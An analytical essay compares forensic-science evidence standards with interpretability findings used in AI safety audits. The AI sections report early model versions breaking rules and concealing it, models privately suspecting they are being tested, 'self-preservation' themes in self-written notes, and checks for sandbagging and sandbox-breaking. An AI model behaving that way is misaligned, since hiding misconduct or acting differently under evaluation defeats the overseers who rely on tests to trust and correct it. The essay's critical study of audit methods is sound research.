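# Forensic-science validity standards as a precedent for interpretability evidence in AI audits

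## Forensic comparison, interpretability findings and the rules for expert evidence

Forensic feature comparison judges whether two items come from the same source by comparing their marks or patterns, such as those on a bullet from a crime scene and one test-fired from a suspect's gun. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network, the kind of program behind today's chatbots. American courts accepted comparisons of bite marks, hair and bullets for decades before anyone measured how often examiners got them wrong. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a review by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, found that several methods in regular use still lacked such measurements. People who audit or regulate AI models now face a related decision, because developers and outside evaluators have begun to offer interpretability findings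 as evidence about a model's safety. The forensic record is an imperfect precedent for that decision.

### What a forensic examiner compares

A feature-comparison method is a procedure for judging whether two samples share a source by comparing their features. The samples may be DNA, hair, fingerprints, handwriting, shoeprints or the scratches that a gun barrel leaves on a bullet. The examiner picks out features in each sample and applies a rule for how similar they must be to count as a match. A laboratory can write that rule down in numbers for DNA from a single person, but for bullets and shoeprints it depends largely on the examiner's judgment, and two examiners may notice different features or weigh the same feature differently.

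Suppose the police find a shoeprint in the mud under a broken window. From its length and tread pattern, an examiner concludes that it came from a class of shoes, size 12 and of one particular model. A juror can understand these features and has a fair idea of how much the match narrows the search, since it rules out most shoes but still leaves a great many. The examiner then looks at the cuts, nicks and gouges that the sole picked up in use, finds the same ones on a shoe from the suspect's wardrobe, and concludes that this shoe made the print. This claim about an individual source is much harder to support. It requires knowing how accurately examiners spot such marks, how often they overlook a mark that would tell two shoes apart, and how rare a given nick is.

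PCAST left the class question aside, because shoe size is not difficult to measure, and concentrated on the claim about the individual shoe. In a leading 2000 textbook on footwear evidence, William Bodziak had allowed a positive identification from a single clear mark if an experienced examiner thought it would not occur on another shoe. PCAST largely accepted that examiners can see the mark, but objected to this condition because it leaves them to judge how common the mark is from memory and guesswork. Firearms work has the same split between class and individual claims. Pistols of different makes leave different marks because their designs differ, while two pistols of the same make differ only in small marks from manufacture and wear.

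### False positive rate and sensitivity

An examiner can declare a false match or miss a real one. Sensitivity is the probability that a method declares a match when two samples come from the same source. The false positive rate is the probability that it declares a match when they come from different sources. For a tool that looks for hidden behaviour in an AI model, sensitivity is the probability that it reports the behaviour when the model has it, and the false positive rate is the probability that it reports the behaviour when the model does not. The counts below are invented.

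| True state of the samples | Match declared | No match declared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Different sources | 10 | 190 | 200 |

Sensitivity here is 90 out of 100, or 90 percent, and the false positive rate is 10 out of 200, or 5 percent. Either number is of little use without the other. For example, an examiner who declares a match every time has perfect sensitivity but a false positive rate of 100 percent.

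The share of declared matches that are wrong depends on how common true matches are among the pairs tested, as well as on the false positive rate. A 5 percent false positive rate therefore does not mean that 5 percent of declared matches are wrong. PCAST calculates the probability that a declared match is correct as *B* / (*B* + *R*), where *B* is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate and *R* is the odds against a common source before the test. In the table, *B* is 18. If same-source and different-source pairs are equally likely before the test, *R* is 1 and a declared match is correct about 95 percent of the time.

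If the same figures apply to AI models and one model in a hundred has the hidden behaviour, *R* is 99 and the probability drops to about 15 percent. Among 10,000 models, the tool flags 90 of the 100 that have the behaviour and 495 of the 9,900 that do not, so only 90 of the 585 flagged models have it. The 15 percent is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true proportion for AI models, but it shows why an auditor who hears that the tool found something should ask what the tool's two error rates are and how likely the problem was before the test.

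### How American courts admit expert evidence

The older American test comes from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to admit the results of an early lie detector that measured blood pressure. The court refused because the method had not "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". According to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for judges, a trial judge applying this test could more or less count how many of the relevant scientists accepted the method. The result therefore depends heavily on who belongs to the relevant field. The Frye court looked to physiologists and psychologists rather than people who operated lie detectors, and PCAST argues that the relevant community for forensic comparison likewise extends beyond the examiners who practise it.

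The Federal Rules of Evidence took effect in 1975. Rule 702, on expert witnesses, made no mention of Frye, and lawyers disputed for eighteen years whether the old test had survived. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Daubert v Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals Inc* (1993), held that it had not. The plaintiffs claimed that Bendectin, a drug against nausea in pregnancy, had caused birth defects. The trial judge had excluded their expert evidence, which drew on animal studies, chemical structure and a reanalysis of epidemiological data, because these were not generally accepted ways of proving causation. The Supreme Court replaced that head count with a duty on the judge, as "gatekeeper", to find out whether the evidence is reliable. It listed five things to consider:

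1. whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has;
2. whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
3. its known or potential error rate;
4. whether standards exist to control how people carry it out;
5. how far the relevant scientific community accepts it.

General acceptance thus remained as one consideration among several. The list is not exhaustive, and a judge may admit evidence that does badly on one item. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the majority was turning trial judges into "amateur scientists", which fairly describes the difficulty even if the majority was right.

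When the case went back to the court of appeals, the plaintiffs lost again. Their experts had done their research on whether Bendectin causes such defects solely for the lawsuit, had not had it peer-reviewed, and had not explained their method. The judges complained that they had only "the experts' qualifications, their conclusions and their assurances of reliability". Two years later, in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court considered experts who did cite studies. These experts blamed a man's lung cancer on industrial chemicals called PCBs, based partly on an experiment in which infant mice developed a different cancer. The Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony because of the "analytical gap" between the studies and the conclusion.

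In *Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a judge's duty to check reliability covers every kind of expert, including those who rely on experience rather than science. A tyre analyst proposed to testify that a defect had caused a blowout. He had devised a four-factor test to rule out other causes such as underinflation, but he discounted some factors that pointed to improper inflation. The Court reasoned that the reliability requirement comes from the word "knowledge" in the evidence rule, and that no clear line separates scientific knowledge from technical skill. Judges keep wide latitude in how they check reliability. The Court suggested that even for a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff, a judge might ask whether others in the trade would accept the tester's preparation.

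The present text, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, *Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), requires a witness with suitable knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party that offers the witness must then show, as more likely than not, that

- the expertise will help the judge or jury;
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
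- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

A 2023 amendment explicitly stated that burden of proof and reworded the last item. The last two items are easy to confuse. The National Academies point out that fingerprint comparison may be reliable in general and still give an unreliable answer when the print in the case is more smudged than any that researchers have used to test examiners.

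Rule 702 applies in federal trials. In 2016, PCAST reported that more than half the states had similar rules, while the rest kept Frye or a variation of it. Neither test binds an AI auditor or regulator outside a courtroom, so they would borrow from this law only because it is sensible.

### AI audits and system cards

An AI audit is a structured examination of a model, or of a developer's claims about it, to establish whether the model has a dangerous ability or tendency and whether its safeguards work. Developers do much of this testing themselves. Outside examiners include the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and the research organisations METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) describes these outsiders' access as voluntary, meaning they can examine only what the developer allows.

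A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a new model to report the tests it and others ran, the results and the safeguards in place. It may be the main evidence available to a customer or an official, even though the company that wrote it wants to sell the model.

Auditors use two kinds of tool. Prompt-only tools send inputs to the model and examine the outputs. Internal-access tools read or change the numbers inside the model while it runs. An interpretability finding is a claim, based on those numbers, about what a model represents or computes. The position paper on behavioural assurance uses "audit gap" to mean the difference between what the law presumes an evaluator can verify and what the evaluator's access allows them to verify. The term comes from financial auditing, where it means the gap between what auditors can verify and what readers of accounts expect.

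### How researchers read a model's internals

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Training fixes the network's weights, which are the constants in that arithmetic. For each input, the layers produce intermediate numbers called activations, and most interpretability work consists of finding structure in them. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them, or they can start from a human concept and search for the part of the network that corresponds to it. Single neurons, the most obvious parts, are poor units for either approach because one neuron typically responds to several unrelated things.

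Auditors might suspect that a chat model answers more cautiously when a prompt looks like a safety test. They would want to know whether the model's activations contain a signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use, and whether that signal affects its answers.

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. Here they would record activations on known tests and on ordinary requests, train the probe to tell the two apart, and run it on new prompts. Sharkey and colleagues caution that probes detect correlations, so this one might respond to the stiff wording of test prompts, and the model might not use the information the probe detects.

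A **sparse autoencoder** is a second network that represents the activations as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Nobody specifies the features in advance. A researcher might read the passages that activate one feature, decide that they all resemble staged scenarios, and label the feature "test scenario". The label is the researcher's interpretation, and of everything described here, assigning it most closely resembles what an examiner does with a scratched bullet.

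**Activation patching** copies activations from one run of the model into another. The auditors run the model on a test prompt and on an ordinary prompt, then repeat the ordinary run, replacing the activations at one location with those from the test run. If the answer becomes more cautious, the activations at that location affect the behaviour.

**Steering** adds or subtracts a chosen pattern in the activations while the model runs. The auditors might subtract the "test scenario" pattern and see whether the model complies with requests it had refused. A change in the output shows that the pattern can influence behaviour at the strength applied, but not that the model relies on it in normal operation.

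Some newer tools **describe a model's internal state in words**, using a language model trained to take activations as input and produce plain English, such as "this looks like an evaluation". These descriptions are the easiest interpretability findings to read but probably the hardest to trust on sight, because a fluent description may be a plausible guess from the context that has little to do with the activations.

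### Why the two fields invite comparison

In both forensic comparison and interpretability, an expert reads patterns that the decision-maker cannot check. PCAST gives the example of a torn ransom note, with half found at the scene and half in the defendant's home. Jurors know from experience how unlikely it is that unrelated scraps would fit. PCAST contrasts this with an expert testifying that a stretch of the DYNC1H1 gene is exactly 174 nucleotides long in two DNA samples. More than 99.9 percent of people have a fragment of that length, so the match means little, but jurors have no way to know that from experience. People tend to overrate such evidence when they cannot judge it. In an online experiment that PCAST cites, mock jurors put the chance of a false fingerprint match at about 1 in 5.5 million, whereas the FBI's own studies suggested roughly one in several hundred.

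The reader of a system card is in much the same position as those jurors. An official who reads that a "test scenario" feature was active in 4 percent of conversations cannot tell whether the figure would be lower in a harmless model. Common sense may help even less than it does with shoeprints. Sharkey and colleagues describe a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face, which people do by simple carrying. The network used a Fourier transform, a technique from the mathematics of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

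Several papers have drawn parts of the comparison. Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed a discipline for investigating AI failures to a standard that courts would accept, with Daubert in mind. They counted internal activations as possible evidence, and the first obstacle they listed was that nobody could yet explain how complex models reach their decisions. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) is closer in method. It assesses tools that detect hidden marks in AI-generated content against the five Daubert factors, cites PCAST, and reports unstable error rates and no controlling standards. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which the AI system produces the forensic evidence.

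Interpretability researchers have started to ask for rules of evidence without looking to the courts for them. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) reviews ten papers in the field and records how fully each discloses the assumptions behind its causal claims. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist of basic evidentiary standards for claims that a small set of components carries out a task, and a tool that uses a language model to check written explanations against it. Such a tool can catch an explanation that cites no evidence, but finding out how often explanations that pass the checklist are false requires testing the method on cases where the answer is already known.

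## How untested forensic methods stayed in use for decades

Bite-mark, hair and bullet-lead comparisons each went wrong at a different point. Dentists who compared bite marks had little support for any step of their reasoning. Hair examiners could see real differences between hairs but did not know how often they were mistaken. FBI chemists measured the composition of bullets well but drew conclusions the measurements did not support.

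### Bite marks

A dentist who analyses a bite mark decides whether an injury came from human teeth and then compares it with a cast of the suspect's teeth. In *Doyle v. State* (1954), an early American bite-mark case, a burglar in Texas had left tooth marks in a piece of cheese, and the police had the suspect bite another piece. His appeal depended on whether they had obtained the second bite lawfully, so the judges had little reason to ask how accurately anyone can match teeth to a bite mark.

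*Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), a draft review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the calls for better evidence back to 1960. In an experiment that year, a British dentist named Fearnhead had several people bite into food. He concluded that courts should examine bite marks in food extremely critically and should never admit an identification from bruises on flesh.

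In *People v. Marx* (1975), three dentists testified that the defendant's teeth had made a wound on a dead woman's nose. The California appeals court acknowledged that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. It upheld the admission of the testimony anyway, partly because the trial court could look at the casts and photographs for itself. Courts in other states then cited *Marx*, and later one another, as a sign that the method was acceptable. The dentists in *Marx* had described the wound as exceptionally deep and clear, but later courts relied on the case even when the mark was an ordinary bruise.

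In *People v. Milone* (1976), an Illinois appeal court reasoned that bite-mark comparison was a logical extension of the accepted principle that everyone's teeth are unique. That principle came from identifying human remains, where a dentist can compare a whole mouth with dental records and X-rays. A bite mark usually shows only the front teeth, and stretching or swelling of the skin can distort it, as can movement by the biter or the victim.

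An Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder in 1992 after a dentist matched his uneven teeth to a bite on the victim, and a judge sentenced him to death. He won a new trial, but a second jury convicted him in 1996, and DNA evidence cleared him in 2002.

The NIST team drew on more than 400 sources and a workshop of almost 50 practitioners, researchers, statisticians and others. They found too little data to show that people's front teeth differ enough to tell individuals apart, that skin reliably records those differences, or that examiners can identify those differences from the mark. Bites by the same person on the same victim can look different, and examiners may disagree about whether an injury is a bite at all. Some researchers had tested bitemark analysis on cadavers, but Sauerwein and colleagues warn that such controlled conditions may make it look more accurate than it is in real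 cases.

By 2018 the American Board of Forensic Odontology, the dentists' professional body, no longer approved the word "match". Its guidelines allowed examiners to report that a person was excluded or not excluded, or that the comparison was inconclusive. The review found that the data did not support even exclusion. Because it examined existing research and did not test examiners, it shows that the evidence is missing but does not give an error rate.

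NIST finalised the review with minor updates in 2023, sixty-three years after Fearnhead's warning. According to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023), a post on a forensic-science and law blog, the conclusions stayed the same, and a NIST-supported committee on forensic dentistry soon had a new remit that excludes standards for bite-mark comparison.

### Microscopic hair comparison

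A hair examiner views a hair from the crime scene and a hair from the suspect side by side under a comparison microscope and compares their colour, thickness, pigment and core. This can rule people out, because a coarse black hair did not come from a head of fine blond ones. If the examiner cannot tell the two hairs apart, the result is much harder to interpret, because its weight as evidence depends on how many other people have hair that would look the same to that examiner.

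In 1974, two Canadian researchers, Gaudette and Keeping, compared 366,630 pairs of scalp hairs from 100 people and found nine pairs they could not tell apart. From this they estimated a chance of about 1 in 4,500 that a matching hair had come from someone else. But every pair came from two different people, and critics pointed out that an examiner who knows this has a reason to keep looking until a difference turns up. An examiner in a criminal case, who has been handed a suspect's hair by the police, may well be inclined to see a match.

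In the 1990s, laboratories learned to recover mitochondrial DNA from hairs without roots, which made a better check possible. In 2002, FBI scientists published a study of 170 hair comparisons from the bureau's own criminal cases. Examiners had called 80 pairs indistinguishable under the microscope, but DNA showed that nine of these pairs, or 11 percent, came from different people. The true share may be higher, because matching mitochondrial DNA does not prove that two hairs came from the same person. People inherit this DNA from their mothers, so maternal relatives share it, and some unrelated people have the same type by chance.

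The 11 percent is the share of declared matches that were wrong, not the false positive rate. Police tend to send in hair from people they already have reason to suspect. If 90 of every 100 pairs shared a source, an examiner who declared every pair a match without looking would be wrong only 10 percent of the time but would have a false positive rate of 100 percent.

The jury that convicted Santae Tribble of murder in Washington, D.C., in 1980 had no such figures. An FBI examiner had matched his hair to one in a stocking mask, and the prosecutor suggested there might be one chance in ten million that the hair in the mask belonged to someone else. In 2012 DNA testing found that none of the hairs from the mask were his, and that one came from a dog. The FBI later reviewed what its examiners had told juries about hair.

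### Bullet lead

The FBI first compared the chemical composition of bullets after President Kennedy's assassination in 1963. From the early 1980s to 2004, it did about 2,500 such analyses for police forces. Examiners measured seven elements in the lead: arsenic, antimony, tin, copper, bismuth, silver and cadmium. If the amounts in a bullet from a victim were close enough to those in cartridges from a suspect's home, the examiner called the bullet and cartridges "analytically indistinguishable". About a fifth of the analyses became evidence at trial.

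The National Research Council's *Forensic Analysis* (2004) collected what examiners had told juries. Some testified that the bullets could have come from the same box, some that they probably had, and at least one that they must have come from the same box or another box the same company made on the same day. In *State v. Earhart*, a Texas case, the examiner said he could determine from 21 years of experience whether bullets came from the same box. He also put the chance that two .22 bullets came from the same batch at about 0.000025 percent, "give or take a zero". He then conceded that he had lumped together several types of .22 bullet and that a batch could contain several hundred thousand bullets.

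These claims depend heavily on assumptions about how factories make ammunition. Most American bullet lead comes from recycled batteries. A smelter melts the lead in a pot that can hold 200,000 pounds, adjusts its hardness and pours it into blocks, sometimes adding more lead as it pours. In one set of measurements, the tin content fell by 60 percent in half an hour. A bullet factory squeezes the blocks into wire and cuts the wire into slugs, and slugs from several machines may go into the same bin. Workers then load the bullets and pack them in boxes of 20 to 50. One melt can therefore supply a huge number of boxes, and its composition can change partway through.

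The FBI had commissioned the council's study in 2002, after years of questions from defence lawyers and the press. The council's expert committee found that the FBI's measuring technique was the best available and that the seven elements were a suitable choice. But it recommended using standard statistical tests, instead of the FBI's rules, to decide whether two sets of measurements matched. It also wanted the FBI to find out how much results varied when different analysts measured the same lead. Nobody could supply the method's sensitivity or false positive rate.

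The inference that matching bullets came from the same box was much weaker. The committee estimated that a volume of lead with a single measurable composition yields between 12,000 and 35 million small .22 bullets, enough to fill between 240 and 700,000 boxes of fifty. Lead from different melts can also match by coincidence. The committee concluded that any reference to "boxes" in testimony was seriously misleading. It also said that an expert should not give a probability that the crime bullet came from the defendant, because nobody knows in detail how ammunition is distributed.

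Suppose, as in the report's arithmetic, that bullets from the same melt match 90 percent of the time and bullets from different melts match once in 500. A match then multiplies the odds that the bullets share a melt by 450, which is strong evidence if the figures are right. But a jury wants to know whether the bullet belonged to the defendant, and hundreds of thousands of other boxes of ammunition may contain lead from the same melt.

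The FBI's press release, *National Academy of Sciences Releases FBI-Commissioned Study on Bullet Lead Analysis*, gave the favorable findings about its instruments before the recommendations on statistics and testimony. The National Research Council's committee thought a match could still be useful if the expert said only that it made it more likely that the bullets came from the same volume of lead, and said how many bullets such a volume might produce. A match described that cautiously was probably of little use to a prosecutor. Although the council had not told the FBI to stop, the bureau suspended the work in 2004 and ended it permanently in September 2005. In December 2008, Jimmy Ates left a Florida prison after ten years, when a court overturned his murder conviction, which had rested largely on bullet lead evidence.

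Bullet lead is the closest of these cases to an interpretability finding. Software reads a model's activations exactly, which no chemist can do with lead. Suppose the auditors' probe from the earlier example correctly sorts 99 percent of new prompts into safety tests and ordinary requests. This is good evidence that the activations differ between the two, but not that the model recognises when it is being tested. The wording, length or subject of the test prompts could produce the same result, just as a bullet could match one box of ammunition but come from another filled from the same melt.

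The committee could ask manufacturers how much lead goes into a pot, but nobody can give an auditor a full list of the prompt properties that might set off a probe. The auditor does have one advantage over a chemist, who cannot run the factory again with different lead. An auditor can rewrite the test prompts in casual language or try activation patching. A probe result reported without any such check deserves about as much weight as the phrase "analytically indistinguishable" did.

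### DNA exonerations and the 2009 report

DNA testing gave courts an independent way to check old convictions. By 2016, according to PCAST, it had exonerated 342 people, 20 of whom had been sentenced to death. Many of their trials had included forensic testimony that sounded conclusive.

These cases prove that serious errors happened but not how often, because they come only from crimes that left biological evidence, which somebody kept and a lawyer later had tested. A bullet-lead match in a shooting without such evidence would never be counted. Still, 342 wrongful convictions made it hard to keep treating experience as proof of accuracy.

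In February 2009, the National Research Council published a wider study that Congress had requested. *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science* (Swofford and Champod, 2022) says that forensic evidence was broadly considered infallible and rarely questioned before then. The 2009 report found a "notable dearth" of published studies establishing the validity of many methods. It concluded that only nuclear DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a specific source consistently and with a high degree of certainty. The methods that had not been shown to do this included fingerprint and firearms analysis as well as bite marks, so the problem extended beyond a few disreputable techniques. Reform was still slow, and Swofford and Champod report continuing resistance among fingerprint examiners to stating their results as probabilities.

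### Why the errors lasted

Nobody seems to have studied whether the habits that kept these methods in court also exist in AI auditing, so the comparisons with interpretability here are inferred from how auditors and researchers work.

Judges follow precedent so that similar cases end in similar ways, but an earlier ruling is not evidence that skin accurately records the shape of teeth. Once a few courts had admitted bite marks, a prosecutor could answer a challenge with a list of rulings instead of a study. AI auditors don't have to reuse methods from earlier audits, but a milder version of this problem could still develop. For example, a paper might show that a probe works on one small model, a developer might cite the paper in a system card for a much larger one, and a competitor might then cite the system card. Interpretability tools also change quickly, which makes it harder for a bad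 one to become established, but an error rate measured for one version may not apply to the next.

**Examiners certified one another.** The American Board of Forensic Odontology certified bite-mark examiners and wrote their voluntary guidelines. At Robert Lee Stinson's murder trial in Milwaukee in 1985, two dentists agreed that his teeth had made the bites on the victim. DNA helped clear him in 2009. Two people who have learned the same unproven rules can easily make the same mistake, so the dentists' agreement was not an independent check. The FBI wrote its own bullet-lead procedure, and in 2004 the National Research Council still had to ask it to publish the details.

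AI developers are in a similar position when their own staff build a tool, run it on the company's model and write up the result. Interpretability researchers do criticise their methods in print, as Sharkey and colleagues did with probes, and anyone can rerun a published method on a model whose weights are public. This is an advantage over the FBI's arrangement, but it may not be enough. Bite-mark specialists had called for better research since 1960, and Sauerwein and colleagues found that these calls went largely unheeded. Outsiders also need the developer's permission to rerun a method on a closed model.

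The third habit was to argue from **uniqueness**. Even if no two people have the same teeth, a dentist still has to work out whose teeth left a bruise. Fingerprint examiners also relied heavily on this argument. Swofford and Champod recount that in 2012 an expert committee had to advise examiners against testifying that a print came from one person to the exclusion of everyone else in the world.

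In interpretability, the closest equivalent to assuming that everyone's teeth are unique is assuming that a feature has only one meaning, so that whatever activates the "test scenario" feature must be a test scenario. The comparison is inexact, since an auditor seldom needs to show that a pattern of activations is unique to one model. The assumption about features is also much easier to check, because a researcher can run the model on a large and varied collection of text and see what else activates the feature. However, researchers may skip this check because the label sounds so natural.

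**Convictions seemed to confirm the methods.** An examiner whose testimony had helped convict a hundred people could cite a hundred juries that agreed, even though their verdicts were partly a product of that testimony. The same circular reasoning could occur when a developer releases a model partly because a probe found no sign of deception. If a year passes without a known incident, the developer may count this in the probe's favour, although a harmless model would have produced the same result with no probe at all. AI auditors do have a source of correction that forensic examiners lacked, because many people use a released model and some of them will report bad behaviour. User reports work poorly, however, for behaviour that is rare or that users cannot recognise.

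All of this mattered more because examiners usually got no feedback when they were wrong. The dentist who matched the bite mark to Ray Krone waited ten years to find out, and most examiners never learned whether they were right. Interpretability differs most from forensic practice in this respect, because researchers can train a model to have a known hidden behaviour and find out the same day whether a tool detects it. Forensic laboratories could have run similar tests by collecting hairs from volunteers and recording whose they were, but they did not do enough of this. However, an auditor who reports that a new commercial model has no hidden goal is in the same position as the hair examiner, because nobody can tell the auditor whether the report is right.

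The FBI did not keep track of its own claims. In 2002 one of its bullet-lead examiners told a Kentucky court that, to his knowledge, "we have never testified" that a bullet came from a particular box. The National Research Council found transcripts in which a colleague had testified to almost exactly that. Auditors could easily avoid this failure by recording each finding, and the data behind it, in a form that others can check when a better method arrives. The 2002 hair study, for example, was possible only because the FBI still had the hairs.

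## Stating what an interpretability finding is asked to prove

Some FBI examiners went from finding that bullets had matching lead to claiming that they came from the same box of ammunition. An AI auditor can avoid this kind of leap by writing down the claim to be tested before running the interpretability tool. An error rate measured for one claim may not apply to another.

Claims based on a model's internals fall roughly into four kinds. A presence claim is that the model represents something, for example that its current prompt is a safety test. A causal claim is that this representation changes what the model does. A hidden-aim claim is that the model pursues a particular goal it does not disclose. An absence claim is that auditors looked for such a goal and found none. These working categories are based on the conclusions developers publish, and no official standard uses them.

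### What each claim needs

A presence claim about safety tests needs a signal that appears on tests but not on ordinary requests that resemble them. Choosing those requests is the hard part. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the UK AI Security Institute asked several models to distinguish its tests from real use. In one comparison of real data with synthetic copies, Opus 5 chose correctly 95 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The models could also reliably recognise another set of tests, which checked whether they would continue to sabotage safety research. The institute thought this was partly because those tests involved higher stakes than ordinary work. An auditor testing a probe on this material would therefore have to add high-stakes real work and low-stakes tests, then report the probe's false positive rate on the real work.

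Even a well-supported presence claim does not show that the representation has any effect. A causal claim needs an intervention such as steering or activation patching. Anthropic used steering on Claude Opus 4.6 to suppress the patterns associated with evaluation awareness, the model's recognition that it may be in a test. According to the result quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6* by the blogger thezvi, the model cooperated modestly more often with misuse and with harmful system prompts (system prompts are standing instructions from whoever sets the model up), while results on other evaluations changed little.

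Anthropic saw this as some evidence that the model might assist with misuse more often in real use than in tests. But it also suggested that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so the same patterns would protect against real misuse too. As thezvi remarks, this should not be hard to check. One could collect real attempts at misuse and see whether the patterns are active there. If they are, the tests probably gave a fair picture, but if not, the tests may have made the model look safer than it is. The experimenters would also need to suppress random patterns of the same strength, since almost any disturbance might make a model refuse less reliably. Even then, the pattern's label could be wrong, because suppressing a mislabelled pattern can also change the model's answers.

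A claim that a model has a hidden aim is harder to support because an aim is seen across many situations, while a reading of activations describes one moment in one situation. The auditor needs evidence that the model works towards the same outcome in different settings, even when this makes it do worse at its assigned task, and that simpler explanations don't account for the behavior.

Anthropic's work on Opus 5 illustrates the gap. It used a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes activations in words. When Opus 5 wrote notes for its own future sessions, the descriptions mentioned "self-preservation". Anthropic said only that the theme was worth monitoring, and pointed out that the phrases were descriptive and in the third person. It did not conclude that the model wants to survive. Such notes do preserve information from one session to the next, so the phrase may just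 describe the notes. Evidence that the model aims to preserve itself would be something like protecting its notes when they are useless for the task and the user has asked it to delete them.

An absence claim depends above all on sensitivity. A tool that has found hidden goals in several models may have missed just as many in others. Anthropic checked Opus 5 for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test of dangerous abilities) by having a language model grade 850 transcripts. The grader marked eighteen as even slightly concerning or strange. In sixteen of these, Opus 5 had found a way to score extra points and rejected it as a kind of cheating. Anthropic concluded that it generally saw no signs of sandbagging that would have affected the results. This audit used only the transcripts, so its conclusion depends on how reliably the grader recognises sandbagging in text, and Anthropic gives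 no figure for that. Reading activations as well might help, but the auditor would then need to know how often that method misses sandbagging.

### What Anthropic has reported

Anthropic's 2026 documents are detailed enough to sort many of their findings this way, though they don't show how OpenAI or Google use such evidence. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic said it had experimented with interpretability methods as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". By Claude Mythos Preview, it was monitoring activations at scale across transcripts from reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for successful answers.

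One method used on Mythos Preview was a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. According to hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, a page of notes on the system card, Anthropic used gradients to identify the causally important features. A gradient estimates how much the output would change if a feature became slightly more or less active. It is quicker to calculate than a full intervention but only approximates one.

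Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes broke rules and covered this up. hugobowne reports in *Overview* that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while they did so. This may not show intent, because the transcripts already contained a cover-up and a concealment feature might respond to any text about concealment. Researchers could check by giving the model the same transcript but presenting it as someone else's work. If the feature responded just as strongly, it would be a poor sign of the model's own intentions.

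Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested but did not say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports such unspoken suspicion in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. Within those conversations, internal signs of suspicion appeared without any open remark in only 6.5 percent of individual turns, and together with one in another 0.3 percent. A further 9.4 percent of turns were ambiguous, and counting them would raise the total from 6.8 to 16.2 percent.

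Anthropic considered the 29 percent low enough, along with other evidence, to believe it had "a reasonably comprehensive understanding of the model's edge-case behavior". This argument uses a presence result to support something close to an absence claim. If the method had missed half the cases, the true share would have been nearer 60 percent, and the argument would look much weaker.

Later documents contain broader conclusions. In the summary of its card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware, while taking some reckless actions, that they are transgressive. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic makes an absence claim about its models as a group, arguing that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful tendencies that run through a model's behaviour unnoticed, is very unlikely.

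Anthropic bases that conclusion on four arguments, which draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the models' particular training, and the alignment assessment. It calls such misalignment "unlikely" on two of these grounds and "somewhat unlikely" on the other two. Several moderate arguments can together make a strong case if they are independent. But one limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, and this could weaken both the current assessment and the experience with earlier models.

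The most recent release is from November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, expressed suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, but still rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing on interpretability research, monitoring, transcript reviews and outside tests.

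| Model and source | Method and finding | Kind of claim | Stated uncertainty | Part in the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, quoted by thezvi | Suppressing evaluation-awareness patterns modestly increased cooperation with misuse | Causal | Anthropic offers a rival explanation | Unclear |
| Mythos Preview, summarised by hugobowne | Analysis of activations found unspoken suspicion of testing in about 29% of transcripts | Presence | 9.4% of turns ambiguous | Added to Anthropic's confidence that it understood the model |
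| Mythos Preview, summarised by hugobowne | Concealment and manipulation features were active during cover-ups | Presence | None in the summary | Anthropic restricted access because of cyber abilities instead |
| Mythos 5, from Anthropic | Interpretability analyses indicated awareness that some actions were transgressive | Presence | Only the word "indicate" | Unclear |
| Opus 5, from Anthropic | NLA descriptions mentioned graders, fabrication and destructive actions | Presence | Mostly an earlier version of the model; no error rate | The verdict on alignment risk does not name it |
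| Opus 5, from Anthropic | An activation probe flags possible cyber misuse | Presence, used as a lead | A second model checks each flag | One of the safeguards at release |
| Several models, from Anthropic | Alignment assessment, including some internal-access work, supports the view that unknown severe misalignment is unlikely | Absence | Evaluation awareness may be more common than believed | Supports the risk rating that later system cards cite |
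| Mythos 5.2, from Help Net Security | Interpretability research is among the evidence for low risk | Absence | Suspicion of testing makes behaviour harder to predict | One of several sources of evidence |

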